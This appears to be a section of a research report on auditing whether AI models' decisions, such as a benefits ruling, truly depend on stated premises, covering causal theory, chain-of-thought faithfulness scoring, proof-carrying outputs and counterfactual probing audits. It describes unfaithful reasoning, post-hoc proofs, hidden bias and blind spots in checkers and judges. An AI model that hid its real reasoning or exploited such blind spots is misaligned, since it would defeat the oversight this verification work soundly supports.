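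Lewis defined causation as a chain in which each event depends on the one before. Testing each link, however, does not establish that the ruling depends on the income. Suppose that at 22,000 the model writes that a hardship exemption applies, and still approves. The income determined which sentence the model wrote, and the ruling may have depended on that sentence, yet the ruling is the same at both incomes. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which an engineer switches a train to another track and the tracks rejoin before the station. An auditor who makes a claim about the ruling therefore needs a probe that measures the ruling.

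An appeal concerns one ruling, but the auditor can't replay the run that produced it with only the income changed. Nakamura found that GPT-4o's output varied even when it was set to pick the most probable token each time, so the auditor can measure only how often the model approves each version of the file.

We can still infer something about the original run from those rates. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its cause, given that both occurred. If the true approval rates are 96% and 11%, at most 11 of every 96 approvals could have remained approvals at the higher income, so at least 85, or about 89%, would have become refusals.

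**Effect size.** Lewis does not quantify "much less." Macar and colleagues counted a hint as effective if it raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points, based on 100 runs with the hint and 100 without. If both rates are near 50%, the difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a 10-point threshold needs more runs. The right threshold also depends on the purpose. A 50-point drop might be a suitable threshold for an individual appeal, but it would miss the 3.7-point difference by religion that Arcuschin and colleagues found across loan applications.

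### When either of two premises would be enough

Approval under this scheme requires all five premises, so changing any one of them should reverse it. Refusal requires only one failed condition. Consider a second applicant, with an income of 22,000 and savings over the ceiling, and a model that applies the rules correctly:

| Income | Savings | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | Under the ceiling | Eligible |
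| 22,000 | Under the ceiling | Not eligible |
| 18,000 | Over the ceiling | Not eligible |
| 22,000 | Over the ceiling | Not eligible |

The last row shows this applicant's file. The model still refuses if the auditor lowers only the income or only the savings. Both effects are zero, as they would be for an irrelevant fact such as the applicant's favourite colour, even though the model applies both rules. The refusal is overdetermined, meaning that either premise is enough to produce it and so neither is necessary.

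Halpern's example is a forest fire after both a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have started it alone. Two earlier definitions, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, count the lightning as a cause because they let the analyst suppose that nobody dropped the match. Halpern's modified definition lets the analyst hold other facts fixed only as they actually were, so the lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is part of it.

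An auditor tests this with a joint alteration, lowering the income and the savings together and measuring how much less often the model refuses. Halpern also requires that no smaller set of changes would work. Without that condition, an auditor could raise the first applicant's income, change their favourite colour, and report that the ruling depended on both. The records should therefore include the single alterations that had no effect.

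The number of possible combinations grows from 31 for five premises to more than a million for twenty. A sufficiency test needs only one probe per premise. The auditor starts with a file that the model approves, such as the one in the first row, and makes one premise unfavourable at a time. If raising only the income produces a refusal, a high income is enough by itself to cause one. However, this test shows what the model does with an otherwise acceptable file, which may differ from what it did with this applicant's.

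Preemption is harder to detect. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. It would still have rejected her if only her gender or only her credit had been different. The same is true in overdetermination, but here her credit played no part in the decision. Halpern's modified definition matches the intuition that her gender was the cause. It holds fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, and under that condition she would have received the loan if she had been a man.

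The benefits model might similarly stop at the high income and never consider the savings. To test this, the auditor would have to lower the income and also prevent the model from finding that the savings are too high. Macar and colleagues report that models often return to an idea after someone removes it from their reasoning, so the auditor might have to intervene repeatedly. The result would also depend on how the auditor describes the case. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire started turns the lightning from part of a cause into a cause. It is safer for an auditor to report which alterations changed the ruling than to declare one premise the real cause.

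The difficulty remains when we use probabilities. In another version of the example, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and accepts 5% of men who fail the check. The probability of necessity is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for Alice's gender and 0.18 for her credit, even though the bank probably never checked her credit. Among rejected women, the probability of necessity for gender is 0.43, so a result for a population may be badly wrong for one applicant.

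These problems mostly affect claims that a premise had no effect. Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three definitions, so a clear result from a single alteration doesn't depend on which definition the auditor uses. A claim of no effect should list the joint alterations the auditor tried. Such claims may need particular care when the premises are reasoning steps, because *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found redundant steps even when the prompt asked for concise reasoning.

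### One set of texts, three faithfulness scores

Confusing these senses can change published results. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined why the same 10,276 cases had scored 82.6% with a keyword search and a panel of three models, but 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The keyword search looked for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, and gave 74.4% on its own. The panel then voted only on the cases that the patterns had missed. Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

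The gap between the combined method and Claude Sonnet 4 varied greatly with the type of hint. In the table, Cohen's kappa is 1 if two methods always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

| Hint | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's endorsement | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
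| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| A stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Information about the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For the professor's endorsement, 883 chains of thought passed the combined method and failed with Claude Sonnet 4, and only 2 did the reverse. In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says it also arrives at B. The text patterns detect the mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 treats the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor as incidental. With metadata, Claude Sonnet 4 was often more lenient and accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" that contained none of the keywords.

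The choice of method also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with only twelve models the plausible range is 0.16 to 0.90.

Young concludes that the text patterns measure whether the reasoning mentions the hint, that Claude Sonnet 4 measures whether the reasoning depends on it, and that both measures are defensible. But Claude Sonnet 4 was given only the text, so it could judge only whether the text presents the hint as a reason. The evidence of counterfactual dependence comes from Young's selection of cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option when the hint was added. The model in the chemistry example gave a different answer without the hint, so the professor probably did influence it, even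 though its analysis sounds independent. Some switches may still have happened by chance, because Young ran each version of a question only once per model.

Young had no human labels to compare with the scores and recommends reporting a range across methods. A range is informative when the methods try to measure the same thing, but these partly measure different things. An auditor should therefore choose one sense of "depend", name the scoring method, and report any other sense as a separate claim. Effects on a network's internal activity also need a separate claim, because *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that concepts that drive an answer don't always appear in the text.

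### The fields of a claim statement

For the first applicant, the auditor's claim could have these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sense of dependence | Counterfactual: the ruling changes when the premise changes |
| Premise | Yearly income, wherever the file states it |
| Alteration | From 18,000 to 22,000, with payslips to match and the rest of the file unchanged |
| Outcome | The final ruling |
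| Scoring method | Exact match with "eligible" or "not eligible"; any other reply counts as a failed run |
| Route | Transitive: any route, through the chain of thought or outside it |
| Scope | This applicant's file, over repeated runs of the named model at the office's usual settings |
| Threshold | Approval rate falls by at least 50 percentage points |
| Estimated effect | 85 points, with a margin of error of about 7, from 100 runs of each version |
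| Joint alterations | None |

A checker can test a claim in this form against the records. If approvals had fallen only from 96% to 60%, the checker would reject the claim, even though the income clearly had some effect.

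## Proofs attached to the reasoning

An auditor has to run the model again to test most kinds of dependence. Logical dependence is the exception because it concerns only the rules and the applicant's file. Someone can prove that "eligible" follows from these, and a computer can check the proof. Computer scientists worked out how to attach such proofs to programs in the 1990s, and several researchers have since tried to attach them to the output of language models.

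### How proof-carrying code works

An operating system's kernel, which controls the rest of the machine, sometimes has to run small programs written by strangers. One kind is a packet filter, which reads each message arriving from the network and decides whether to pass it to an application. A faulty filter could corrupt the kernel's memory. The kernel can check every operation while the filter runs, but this slows the filter down. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, George Necula and Peter Lee (1996) instead had the programmer attach a proof that the filter was safe. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter at full speed.

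Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the general method. The code consumer, the party that will run the program, publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each, such as reading memory only inside the packet. The policy also states what the consumer guarantees when it starts the program and what must be true when the program finishes.

The code producer then computes a verification condition, a logical statement derived from the program's instructions. If the statement is provable, the program obeys the policy. The producer works backwards from the last instruction, adding a requirement wherever the policy imposes one. Suppose a filter checks that a packet has at least 24 bytes and then reads the 24th. The verification condition is "if the packet has at least 24 bytes, the 24th byte lies inside it", which is easy to prove. Without the length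 check, the condition becomes "the 24th byte lies inside the packet", which has no proof because it is false for packets shorter than 24 bytes.

Finding a proof can be hard, especially for programs with loops, where the producer must also supply a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. But the producer does this work only once. The consumer recomputes the verification condition from the program it received and checks that the attached proof establishes exactly that condition. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe. The consumer therefore doesn't need a signature or have to know who wrote the program.

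### What the consumer still has to trust

Even after the checker accepts a proof, the consumer still relies on the policy, the checker, and the program that computes the verification condition. Necula's policy for one compiler included rules about how data is laid out in memory, for example that a non-empty list occupies two readable memory cells, the second of which points to the rest of the list. If such a rule were wrong, the checker could accept an unsafe program. Necula proved the rules sound, but in a separate argument that the consumer's checker did not examine.

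In *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felty (1999) moved these rules out of the trusted base. They defined each type of data from first principles, so the producer could prove the rules as lemmas and the consumer could check those proofs too. They also moved the description of what each machine instruction does from the program that computes the verification condition into the policy. The proofs became more complicated, but the consumer had less to trust, and producers were no longer tied to one programming language.

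*Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) explicitly aims for the smallest possible set of axioms and the simplest possible verifier. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues) lists the logic, the checker, and the formal definition of "safe" as what must still be trusted. The definition must be trusted because a proof can only show that a program meets the definition someone wrote.

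For the benefits office, a formal version of the scheme's rules would take the place of that definition. The provider would attach a proof that the applicant meets all five conditions, including that 18,000 is within the limit of 20,000. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, called proof-carrying output, and demonstrates it on a tax calculation. A named authority publishes the rules in a form that a computer can evaluate. The AI returns an answer with a proof that it complies with them, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer. Avni and colleagues leave open whether the inputs are genuine and whether the published rules are right. Their proof also covers only one answer, while Necula's covers every run of a program.

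### Chains of thought as typed programs

Neither kind of proof involves the model's chain of thought. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) tries to make the reasoning itself checkable using the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which each logical statement corresponds to a type of data and each proof to a program that produces data of that type. For example, a proof of "if P then Q" is a program that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q. A computer can therefore check a proof much as it checks that a program never adds a number to a name.

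Perrier had GPT-5 write its solutions to school arithmetic problems as short programs. One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 separate fruit:

| Step | Operation | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Take the numbers from the question | 6, 20 and 67 | Count |
| 1 | Multiply 6 by 20 | 120 | Count |
| 2 | Add 120 and 67 | 187 | Count |
| Conclusion | Report the result of step 2 | 187 | Count |

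The checker turns the program into a graph in which each operation is linked to its inputs and its result. It checks that each operation has suitable inputs and compatible units (adding dollars to a number of raspberries would fail), and that a path of valid steps connects the premises to the answer. Perrier used two standards. The relaxed one requires such a path, and suitable inputs in at least 30% of the steps. The strict one raises that share to 80%, requires compatible units in at least 80% of the operations, and adds a consistency check. Both are weaker than an ordinary proof, which fails if a single step is invalid.

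The system attempted each problem several times, discarded the attempts that failed the standard, and gave the most common answer among the rest. If every attempt failed, it gave no answer. Perrier tested it on 199 problems:

| | Answer without working | Relaxed standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all problems | 19.6% | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Problems with at least one accepted attempt | – | 140 | 112 |
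| Accuracy of accepted attempts | – | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy of rejected attempts | – | 40.9% | 42.4% |

The system scored lower overall under the strict standard because it left more problems unanswered. When it answered, it was right on about 139 of 140 problems under the relaxed standard and 108 of 112 under the strict one.

The gain of 50 percentage points over the baseline overstates what the checking achieved, because the baseline lacked written working as well as checking. Perrier reports an accuracy of 35.7% when the system used every attempt without filtering, which would mean the filter added about 34 points. But the totals for accepted and rejected attempts imply that 63.5% of all attempts were correct, and it is hard to see how voting among them could have produced only 35.7%.

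The accuracy of accepted attempts shows that the checks help find right answers. They can't guarantee that an answer is right, because a program that added 6 and 20 instead of multiplying them would still have compatible units throughout and conclude that the bush has 93 raspberries.

### Koomullil's certificates and the trust boundary

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) draws a trust boundary between the components that interpret text, including language models, and the calculations on their outputs, which the proof assistant Lean can check. The framework does not attempt to prove anything about the model's reasoning.

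One certificate deals with answers that contradict their sources. Koomullil gives the example of a medical system that recommends a drug and says the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range, although the drug's label says otherwise. A score that counts only supporting evidence could still give this answer 95%. In Koomullil's method, one model splits the answer into claims, and another scores how strongly the source documents support or contradict each claim. The remaining steps are arithmetic. The system labels the claims, adds up their weights, and releases the answer only if the sources support enough of it and contradict little enough of it. Lean confirms that the labels match the scores, the totals are right, and the decision to release follows the rule.

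Passing Lean isn't enough, because an author can leave a proof unfinished with a placeholder called "sorry" or declare any statement to be an axiom. The verifier therefore has Lean list every assumption behind the certificate, and rejects the certificate if the list includes anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms and the assumptions the author declared openly. The listing takes less than a second and requires no access to the model.

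Some of the declared assumptions are standard results in mathematics or cryptography that somebody could eventually prove in Lean. Five concern language or the behaviour of models, and the verifier has to keep taking them on trust:

| Component | What the verifier takes on trust |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase judge | It correctly separates rewordings from changes of meaning |
| Support judge | Its scores for support and contradiction are correct |
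| Claim splitter | The separate claims add up to the original answer |
| Confidence scores | No reasoning step is less reliable than its score suggests |
| Repeated sampling | The runs are independent and come from the same distribution |

Koomullil wants every deployment to keep test results for each component it uses and to repeat the tests on a schedule, which is monthly for the support judge. An audit of the benefits model would also have to assume that the 100 runs are independent, because the margin of error is valid only if they are.

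Koomullil tested the contradiction certificate on answers to questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The system blocked all 264 answers in which Koomullil had altered a claim to contradict the sources, along with 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. A simpler method, which compared the overall similarity of the answer and the documents, had to block 26.6% of the unaltered answers to catch every contradiction.

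These results have several limits. The 6.4% false-block rate applies when the system requires support for half of the answer. When it requires support for 90%, which one of the paper's tables marks as the setting registered in advance, the rate is 22.7%. Koomullil also reworded three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs. A baseline that looked only for contradictions did almost as well, catching 97.7% with 4.4% false blocks. GPT-5 wrote the alterations, was part of the panel that confirmed they were contradictions, and judged support, so it may be unusually good at recognising contradictions of the kind it writes. The perfect score is evidence about GPT-5, because Lean guaranteed only that each decision followed from GPT-5's scores.

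Search systems represent a text as an embedding, a list of numbers, and treat texts with similar numbers as similar in meaning. In another experiment, Koomullil checked whether every change of meaning moved the embedding further than every harmless rewording did. For 209 short questions, this was true only 30% of the time with one embedding model and 20% with another. For 64 long paragraphs, it was true 100% and 98% of the time. An auditor choosing probes therefore can't rely on embeddings to confirm that a short reworded premise has kept its meaning.

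### A proof written after the answer

A valid proof doesn't show how the model reached its conclusion, because the model may have written the proof afterwards.

The Lean file for OpenAI's 9/4 result on matrix multiplication, from late 2026, for example, would pass whether the AI had derived 9/4 step by step, had guessed the number and then looked for an argument, or had handed rough notes to a second system that wrote the formal version. Mathematicians want proofs to work this way, but an auditor could not tell from the file which of these had happened.

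In one documented case, the answer did come before the proof. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model ran a one-line program that tried every possible divisor, and answered yes. When they asked for better evidence, it produced a Pratt certificate, which uses another number a to prove that a number N is prime. Dividing a^(N − 1) by N must leave remainder 1, and for every prime p that divides N − 1, dividing a^((N − 1)/p) by N must leave some other remainder. For example, a = 3 shows that 7 is prime, because 3^6 = 729 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, while 3^3 = 27 leaves 6 and 3^2 = 9 leaves 2.

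The model then wrote a Lean version of the proof. Someone who saw only that version might think the model had answered the question using Pratt's method, when it had used trial division. Bowers and Ludäscher don't regard this as a fault, because they deliberately separate how an AI discovers an answer from how a user justifies it, and only the justification matters for a question about prime numbers. An audit of premise dependence, however, examines how the AI discovered the answer.

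The same problem arises in the benefits office, where even a model that approves everyone can attach a valid proof to its ruling on the applicant who earns 18,000. Perrier presents a typed program as strong evidence that the reasoning is faithful, but later concedes that the written traces do not necessarily drive the model. In 19% of cases, less than half of the typed program matched the chain of thought in ordinary language. The high accuracy of accepted programs doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, since a model can be right for reasons it didn't write down.

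A certificate can still establish that a conclusion logically depends on a premise if it includes both a proof and a counterexample. The proof shows that "eligible" follows from the rules and the five premises. The counterexample is an imaginary applicant who meets the other four conditions but earns 22,000 and is ineligible under the rules. Together they show that the conclusion follows with the income premise but not without it. Lean's list of assumptions could not replace the counterexample. It might show that this proof used the income premise, but another proof might not need it, for example if the file stated the income twice.

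### Releasing only answers that pass the checker

The timing of the proof matters less if the office can't issue a ruling without one. Suppose the model tries to approve everyone, and for the applicant's real file it produces a valid proof in 96 of 100 runs. If the income were 22,000, the model would still try to approve, but "eligible" would no longer follow from the premises, and a sound checker would reject every attempt. The effect of the income on the released ruling is then:

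effect = P(approval released, income 18,000) − P(approval released, income 22,000) = 0.96 − 0 = 0.96

The released approval depends on the income by construction, even though the model ignores it. The auditor also knows without running a probe that the second probability is zero, provided that the income reaching the checker is the one in the file. The auditor can certify only the behaviour of the whole system, so the claim has to name the system and the version of the checker, and someone must separately confirm that no ruling bypasses the check. A probability of zero doesn't show what an applicant earning 22,000 would receive. A model that tries to approve everyone would never produce a refusal, so that applicant would get no ruling.

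Koomullil recommends this division of labour for AI agents that act on a computer. The model proposes an action, and a small checked program decides whether to carry it out. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) applies the idea to individual steps of a proof. The model writes an outline with gaps, and the checker expands it into precise statements. The checker then either proves each statement itself or checks a proof from another program. If a step fails, the model revises only that step. The system accepts a theorem only when every step has passed, so the model can't get a result accepted by asserting it confidently.

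The arrangement is less effective when the rules leave room for judgement. If the scheme allows but does not require the office to approve someone in hardship, valid proofs might exist for both approval and refusal, and a caseworker's note could influence which one the model produces. In the loan case that Arcuschin and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4 similarly used the same debt ratio to justify opposite decisions.

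An unstated factor can also affect whether an applicant gets a ruling. Suppose the model completes a valid proof for 96% of eligible applicants overall but only 90% of those who mention a minority religion. Every released ruling would be correct and no proof would refer to religion, yet religion would have affected who was approved. The auditor would need probes to discover this.

Avni and colleagues add a step between checking an answer and acting on it. The user records the question, rules, answer, proof and checker version in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. This would prevent the office from refusing someone and inventing the justification when they appeal, but it would not show that the proof existed before the model's answer was fixed.

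### When the formal premise is wrong

The checker receives a formal statement such as "yearly income = 18,000", not the applicant's file. Someone or something has to extract that statement from the file. Suppose another applicant's file gives an income of 1,900 a month, or 22,800 a year, and the model enters 1,900 as the yearly figure. The checker will accept the proof that 1,900 is within the limit, because the proof is valid.

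Contradictory premises are worse, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. If the file states an income of 18,000 but the payslips add up to 22,000, and the model enters both as the applicant's exact income, the checker would accept proofs of both "eligible" and "not eligible". A certificate should therefore include evidence that its premises are consistent, such as an example of an applicant for whom all of them are true.

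Kommuru and colleagues warn that the layer that translates statements for outside programs must still be trusted and is a common source of subtle errors, though they don't measure how often it fails. Perrier's system uses simple text patterns to match steps to operations and asks GPT-5 when the patterns fail, so a language model translates some of its own reasoning. Koomullil guards against omissions by requiring that the separate claims match the original answer once they are recombined and converted to a standard form. In a sample of 200, the share of contradictions caught changed by less than 5 percentage points when a different model split the answers. This is reassuring but doesn't show that either model split them correctly.

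The rules can also be wrong or incomplete. Koomullil tested a certificate for agents by inserting 18 unsafe actions into file-management tasks. The checked program blocked 12, and an ordinary list of forbidden commands blocked 5. Of the six that the checked program missed, five were deletions within the number the task allowed, and the sixth broke a rule Koomullil had left out for that task. The proofs behind this certificate rely on no axioms, not even Lean's standard three. Koomullil accepts that this guarantees only that Lean evaluated the stated property correctly, and that the property itself may still be the wrong one.

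An office can reduce these risks by translating as little as possible. Avni and colleagues propose that the authority that makes the rules publish the formal version, so that each provider doesn't write its own. Lawyers could then test that version on borderline cases, such as an income of exactly 20,000. The system could also take the income from a database field instead of asking a model to find it in a letter. If a model still has to read the file, the auditor can change the income in the file and check that the formal premise changes with it.

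### Premises that new facts can overturn

Most legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless some further fact defeats them. For example, if the scheme has a hardship exemption, "the income is 22,000, so the applicant is not eligible" is a reasonable conclusion until someone shows that the exemption applies. In an ordinary proof, by contrast, adding a premise never makes the proof invalid.

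One way to represent such reasoning is as a graph of arguments that attack one another. Consider three arguments about this applicant:

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The income is over the limit, so the office should refuse | – |
| B | The hardship exemption applies, so the limit doesn't | A |
| C | The applicant missed the deadline for claiming the exemption | B |

A simple procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats with those that remain. Here it accepts C and rejects B, which leaves A with no surviving attacker, so the refusal stands. If the applicant proves that the claim was on time, C disappears and the result reverses. A checker can confirm that someone applied the procedure correctly to these three arguments, but not that the list is complete or that missing the deadline rules out the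 exemption.

Bowers and Ludäscher tried this on a US Supreme Court case, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*. The question was whether a disability rights campaigner could sue over a hotel's inaccessible booking website when she had never intended to stay there. Claude extracted 40 arguments from four legal briefs, and 52 attacks and 40 support relations between the arguments. It then wrote a program that checked the graph and confirmed that every attack and support relation joined two arguments on the list. The program also printed that the arguments were in a consistent chronological order, but it would print this for any graph because that part of the code contains no test. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code and decide whether to trust it.

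Claude also concluded that the case was close because 21 arguments favoured the campaigner and 19 favoured the hotel. Those totals depend on how finely Claude divided the briefs, and a decisive precedent counts the same as a minor point.

A certificate for a defeasible ruling can show that the conclusion survives the listed arguments under a stated procedure. It should name the person who judged each attack legally sound, since Bowers and Ludäscher leave that judgement to experts. A tribunal that finds a missing argument can add it to the graph and run the procedure again.

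## Records of tests that change a premise

To show that the model would have ruled differently on a different file, the auditor needs records of tests that change a premise, because neither a proof nor an argument graph shows this. Nakamura's audit of GPT-4o is unusually well documented, and its mistakes are as useful as its results for deciding what these records should contain.

### How Nakamura's audit works

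The audit uses ProntoQA, a collection of logic puzzles about made-up creatures. Each puzzle comes with a correct proof, so the auditor knows in advance which premises every step needs. Here is a short puzzle in the same style:

- Premise 1: Rex is a bunpus.
- Premise 2: Every bunpus is a belnus.
- Premise 3: Every belnus is a belvus.

A model that solves the problem writes "Rex is a belnus" (step 1) and then "Rex is a belvus" (step 2). Step 1 needs premises 1 and 2, and step 2 needs step 1 and premise 3.

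To test premise 2, the software replaces "belnus" with an invented word, "zqbelnus", and the model solves the puzzle again. The software then converts the conclusion of each step to a standard form, so that a difference in phrasing doesn't count as a change of conclusion. For example, "So Rex must be a belnus" and "Rex is a belnus" both become is(Rex, belnus).

The model also solves the puzzle with a control probe, in which the premise has new wording but the same meaning, such as "All bunpuses are belnuses". If the conclusion changes here too, the model may be reacting to the wording. Comparing the three conclusions gives one of five verdicts:

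| Verdict | Conclusion with the invented word | Conclusion with the control probe |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Changes | Stays the same |
| Insensitive | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Input-sensitive | Changes | Changes |
| Unstable | Stays the same | Changes |
| Unparseable | The software can't normalise a conclusion it needs | |

A benefit ruling would count as grounded in the applicant's income if the model approved the claim at 18,000, refused it at 22,000, and still approved it when the file contained "earns 18,000 a year" instead of "yearly income: 18,000".

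### Replacing a word everywhere or in one place

"Belnus" appears in both premise 2 and premise 3, so the auditor has to decide where to replace it. Consistent substitution replaces it in every premise, which keeps the chain of reasoning intact. Local substitution replaces it only in the premise under test, which can break the chain. A model that reasons correctly should respond as follows:

| Premise under test | Where the new word goes | Step 1 | Step 2 |
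|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bunpus) | Everywhere | Rex is a belnus | Rex is a belvus |
| 1 (bunpus) | Premise 1 only | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |
| 2 (belnus) | Everywhere | Rex is a zqbelnus | Rex is a belvus |
| 2 (belnus) | Premise 2 only | Rex is a zqbelnus | Doesn't follow |
| 3 (belvus) | Everywhere | Rex is a belnus | Rex is a zqbelvus |
| 3 (belvus) | Premise 3 only | Rex is a belnus | Rex is a zqbelvus |

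Consistent substitution identifies the right step for premises 2 and 3 but no step for premise 1. Local substitution detects premise 1, but it also shows step 2 as depending directly on premises 1 and 2, although step 2 depends on them only through step 1.

Nakamura removes these extra reports with a cascade filter. If a step and the one just before it both respond to the same premise, the filter labels the later change a cascade and doesn't count it as a direct dependency. With both kinds of substitution, the filter raised the share of reported dependencies that were real from 60.4% to 75.6%, while the share of real dependencies found fell only from 90.5% to 89.5%. The filter works because each ProntoQA proof is a single chain of steps. The benefit ruling combines five separate conditions, so a step often doesn't build on the sentence just before it, and the filter would need a different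 rule.

### How well the audit found the dependencies

GPT-4o solved 50 puzzles, each with three to five steps of reasoning and four to seven premises. The audit produced 1,127 records, which Nakamura calls certificates, each covering one step and one premise. The software matched 1,031 of them to a step in the correct proof.

With consistent substitution, the audit found 150 of the 183 real dependencies it could score and reported another 39 that were not in the proofs. Its precision, the share of reports that were real, was therefore 150/189, and its recall, the share of real dependencies it found, was 150/183. The F1 score combines the two into one number, which is 1 for a perfect method:

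F1 = 2 × 150 / (2 × 150 + 39 + 33) = 0.806

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.226 | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| Simple text comparison | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Consistent substitution | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
| Both substitutions with the cascade filter | 0.756 | 0.895 | 0.819 |

Self-consistency is a weak method to compare against because it only runs the same puzzle several times and checks whether the answers agree, without changing any premise. To use it as a test of dependence, Nakamura treated every step that stayed the same across runs as depending on every premise, so most of the resulting claims of dependence were bound to be wrong.

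The simple text comparison is a more informative baseline, and it scored within 0.02 of the audit. Its score of 0.787 falls inside the 95% confidence interval for the audit's score, 0.760 to 0.852. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the text comparison scored slightly higher than the audit, 0.874 against 0.872, because that model's wording was so regular that normalisation made little difference.

Dependencies are easy to detect in ProntoQA. If premise 2 is "every bunpus is a zqbelnus", a model that solves the puzzle has to write "zqbelnus" in step 1, so any method that detects new words will find the dependency. A benefit ruling, however, is one of two fixed words whatever the income is. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on benefit rulings.

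The scores also leave out the records that the software could not read. Under consistent substitution, 124 of the 1,031 were unparseable. When Nakamura counted all the unscored dependencies as misses, F1 fell to 0.703. Under local substitution, the software could normalise only 69.2% of the outputs, probably because a model faced with a broken puzzle stops writing in the expected form. A certificate should state how many runs the software failed to read, because a result from the readable runs alone can mislead if the failures are concentrated in the altered files.

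### A finding that came from the blind spot

In 33 puzzles, 66% of the total, a step did not change when the software changed a required premise. Nakamura describes these as the "right answer" reached by "wrong reasoning". All 33 involve premises like "Rex is a bunpus", and the table of substitutions shows why the step stayed the same. If the software renames "bunpus" everywhere, Rex becomes a zqbunpus, every zqbunpus is a belnus, and Rex is still a belnus. A model that used the premise perfectly would write the same step. The audit missed 33 dependencies in total, so each of the 33 puzzles is in this group because of a single miss.

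The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the same conclusion. The audit made no false reports on that model, yet it placed 49 of 50 puzzles in the "wrong reasoning" group. Nakamura acknowledges that the model's uniform style triggers the blind spot in almost every puzzle. The audit also lists 30 cases in which GPT-4o cited a premise but did not respond to it, and both published examples involve this type of premise.

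Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the benefits model's ruling depends on the applicant living in the district. If the auditor renames the district in both the file and the scheme's rules, the applicant still meets the residence rule, so a model that checks residence carefully will still approve. The auditor should instead change the applicant's district in the file and leave the rules alone. A verdict of "insensitive" is evidence against dependence only if a model that used the premise would have changed its answer, so the certificate should state what answer the auditor expected from such a model.

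### What the published records prove

Nakamura's release contains every altered prompt and the reply to it, the original replies, the verdicts, the source code, and the five runs per puzzle used for self-consistency.

A verifier can check the release in three stages. First, hashes confirm that the files are intact. Second, a validator confirms that the records are complete, refer to one another correctly, contain the right prompts and match the right steps. Third, a program recomputes every published figure from the saved records without calling a model. Nakamura separated this calculation, which always gives the same result for the same files, from the model calls, whose results can vary.

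The release therefore proves that the verdicts follow from the replies, but not that GPT-4o wrote the replies, because invented replies with matching hashes would pass all three stages.

Genuine replies can also support false conclusions, as they did in the audit's first version. Its software made replacements one after another and sometimes added the prefix "zq" more than once, so one premise might mention a "zqzqzqfumpus" and another a "zqfumpus". This mismatch broke the chain of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out the gap instead of completing the chain, and Nakamura interpreted this as a reasoning strategy particular to that model. After the probes were repaired, its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed the renamed chain.

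The first version had also found that the audit became less accurate on longer chains, but this pattern disappeared after the corrections. That version had given Claude Sonnet 4 an F1 of 0.161, which rose to 0.320 when Nakamura adapted the normalisation to that model's style. The new version withdraws both figures.

Someone had to look at the prompts to find the faulty probes. Recomputing the verdicts would not have exposed them, because the wrong results followed from the saved replies. For the benefits model, a checker should compare each altered file with the original and confirm that only the income and the matching payslips differ.

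### Why a probe needs a control

Control probes made almost no difference on ProntoQA. When Nakamura left them out of the version with both substitutions and no filter, F1 fell from 0.724 to 0.722. Normalisation had already removed most differences in wording, so this result may not hold for ordinary prose.

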